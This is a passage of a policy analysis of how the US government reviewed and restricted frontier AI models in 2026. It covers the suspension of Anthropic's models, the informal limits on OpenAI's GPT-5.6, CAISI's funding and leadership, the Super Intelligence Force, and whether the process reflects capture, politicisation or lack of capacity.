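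A White House official objected to that description in a statement added to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

This is probably right legally, since the order rules out licensing, but a developer is unlikely to treat a request from the government as optional. OpenAI had said that a staggered release was not its preference, but it accepted one two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway.

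The informal request also left less to examine than the order against Anthropic. Lutnick's letter was signed, stated its ground and included citations that lawyers could dispute. Nobody has produced an equivalent document for GPT-5.6, so there is nothing to appeal and no official is clearly accountable for the delay or the later clearance.

### CAISI and the bodies above it

CAISI tested models in both cases with very little money. Its reported budget is $10 million or $15 million a year. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, that would pay for 33 or 50 people, compared with the 46 to 58 needed under the earlier estimate, and would leave nothing for computing.

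Computing is expensive too. OpenAI said it spent 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by the processors that run AI models) attacking GPT-5.6 to find its weaknesses. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, or between 9 and 14 per cent of CAISI's annual budget. Matching this effort for 30 models a year would cost $42 million.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director, the Associated Press reports. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why. By November the centre had lost staff, taken its new name and reportedly gained an informal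 line to the White House.

On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to use independent auditors to check whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Working as intended is a peculiar standard for a safety audit. Mythos 5 finds software flaws because Anthropic built it to do so, and it would pass such an audit however useful it was to a criminal. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

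#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new group to coordinate federal policy on 4 October. Its leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role in overseeing it. It will also examine how agencies learn of hacks and jailbreaks and how they could respond under existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

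Clayton is a generalist by training. He spent more than two decades at a corporate law firm and later chaired the SEC and the board of the investment company Apollo (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). He should know better than most officials how a government supervises an industry-funded regulator such as FINRA. But he will depend on others for the technical work, and the choice of those people is less reassuring.

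At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). David Sacks, whose phone call reportedly derailed the May order, now serves on the president's technology advisory council, apparently the same body. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen helps fund Leading the Future. Both men come from the investment business, which would benefit from light regulation, though this does not show that anyone will soften the report.

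Congress could replace much of this with a statute. Besides the American AI Security Act, De Mooy mentions the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The incident-reporting bill would be easier to carry out, and would at least give Congress a record that did not depend on leaks.

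### The ten questions applied

The answers below are based on what an outsider can find. Where the records lack the information, we follow the earlier rule and assume the worse answer.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a developer predict a review? | No | Officials keep the threshold classified and share it as they see fit |
| 2. Is the clock clear? | Only its maximum length | No public rule covers when it starts or what happens when it runs out |
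| 3. Who pays, and could they stop? | Taxpayers, with help from a developer | Congress could cut CAISI's budget, and Anthropic could withdraw its computing power |
| 4. Are there enough specialists? | Probably not | The budget is too small, and work on two companies' models overlapped in late June |
| 5. Do different people test and decide? | Partly | CAISI tested and Lutnick decided on Fable 5, but there is no public finding |
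| 6. Is there a signed record of changes to findings? | No | Nobody has published such a record or a rule requiring one |
| 7. Where do senior reviewers come from and go? | Known only at the top | The leaders' careers are public, but the testers' are not |
| 8. Does a contact log cover everyone? | No | The reported calls by Jassy and Sacks became known through the press |
| 9. Is there an outcome, date and reason for every model? | No | Lutnick wrote letters to Anthropic, but no such document exists for GPT-5.6 |
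| 10. Can both sides appeal? | No | Anthropic had to negotiate, and outsiders have no route to challenge a clearance |

This is a poor result, though the unpublished framework may answer some of the questions better. If it does, the companies that attended the August briefing know those answers. The fifth answer is the most encouraging, because the government already assigns testing and deciding to different people. Making that separation useful would require a signed finding and a rule against editing it.

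### Capture, politicisation or lack of capacity

Several of the most suspicious facts have more than one plausible explanation.

| Fact | As capture | As politicisation | As lack of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only selected companies have seen the framework | They can prepare while newcomers guess | Officials can make exceptions unseen | A small staff briefs only the companies it expects to review |
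| CAISI stopped publishing evaluations | Developers avoid bad publicity | The White House controls the news | Poor fit if the reported instruction is genuine |
| Commerce suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Another AI company's report came first | Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon | Officials had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is |
| The government limited GPT-5.6 | Poor fit, since OpenAI did not want it | Officials approved customers one by one | The testers needed more time |
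| CAISI has no permanent director | Poor fit, since OpenAI wants a stronger centre | The government dismissed one within days | Nobody has the standing to defend its staff or budget |

Capture is the weakest explanation for the two decisions. Both went against the developer under review, which rules out ordinary leniency. Amazon builds its own models and might have wanted a rival suspended, but it also had a good deal to lose, because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has invested heavily in the company. Its researchers may simply have found a flaw and reported it.

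The secret framework fits capture better, because it gives large companies an advantage over new ones. The companies also had access to the government. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order. But Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that the industry sought the secrecy, and several large developers had not read the framework when the White House decided to withhold it.

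The evidence for politicisation is stronger, at least for the suspension. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a disagreement about the military use of its models, and in August a federal judge struck down one such designation for violating the company's constitutional rights. When asked in September whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). His answer seems to describe loyalty more than safeguards. The same article credits the reconciliation partly to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who got on well with Lutnick and, at a meeting of ministers, praised one of the president's posts about data centres.

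There are innocent readings, however. "What we asked" may refer to the new filter and the agreement on later tests. The judge's ruling concerned another department. The government's restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later also weakens Sexton's argument that it singled out Anthropic. Officials used a legal order for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI, but Fable 5 was already in public use, while OpenAI could still postpone its launch.

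Lack of capacity is the best supported of the three as a general condition. It does not depend on anyone's motives, and it probably contributed to both decisions. Anthropic points out that neither governments nor developers have an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how much skill it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but if the government adopts the scale unchanged, the companies will have written the standard for restricting their own products.

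The shortage is also partly the government's choice. The NSA has far more money and technical staff than CAISI, and the order puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered. The administration also dismissed a CAISI director within days and reportedly stopped the centre's publications, so Congress is not to blame for all of the centre's weakness. Lack of capacity and politicisation are hard to separate here, because a weak centre is also easier to overrule.

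Knowing what CAISI wrote about Fable 5 before 12 June, if anything, would help to decide between the explanations for the suspension. If its testers recommended a suspension, Lutnick mostly followed his experts. If they judged the safeguards adequate, he overruled them and should explain why. If they wrote nothing, the government withdrew a product from the world market without asking its own testers.

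### What critics and defenders say

The broadest criticism concerns secrecy. Rocco reports in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* that 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on AI, then insists that the process "must be public". This demand is modest, since the administration could meet it without disclosing how any particular test works.

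Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, makes a more basic objection. He told the Associated Press that the administration is turning model safety into a national security matter, decided in secret at the executive's discretion, and that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order's threshold measures only hacking ability, which supports his point. But a reviewer with 30 days who must also consider privacy and consumer rights has less time to examine the risk of attacks on hospitals, and other agencies can deal with many of those other problems after release.

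Defenders of the arrangement can point to its speed. Lutnick acted three days after the launch of Fable 5, and the government finished its extra tests of GPT-5.6 in under two weeks, well within the order's 30 days. No new statute or formal rule could have taken effect that quickly. But speed explains only why the reasons came late, since a short public account of each decision would have delayed nothing once Anthropic's models were back and GPT-5.6 was on sale.

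Secrecy about test methods is justified, but the case for a classified threshold is weaker, because export controls have long worked with published thresholds. There is hardly any case for keeping the framework itself secret, since the order left it unclassified and the White House has already shown it to companies with an interest in the result.

The most serious defence of the arrangement is its closeness to the president. CAISI could not get a larger budget or make the NSA share its results on its own, but a group chaired by the Director of National Intelligence might manage both. Presidential backing could also bring other departments into a decision like the one on Fable 5, which Commerce took without their formal review. But Clayton, Lutnick and the acting head of CAISI all work for the same president, so their agreement would be a weak check on what he wants. Clayton's group could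 still remove one common complaint well before its report is due by recommending that the White House publish a document it never classified.
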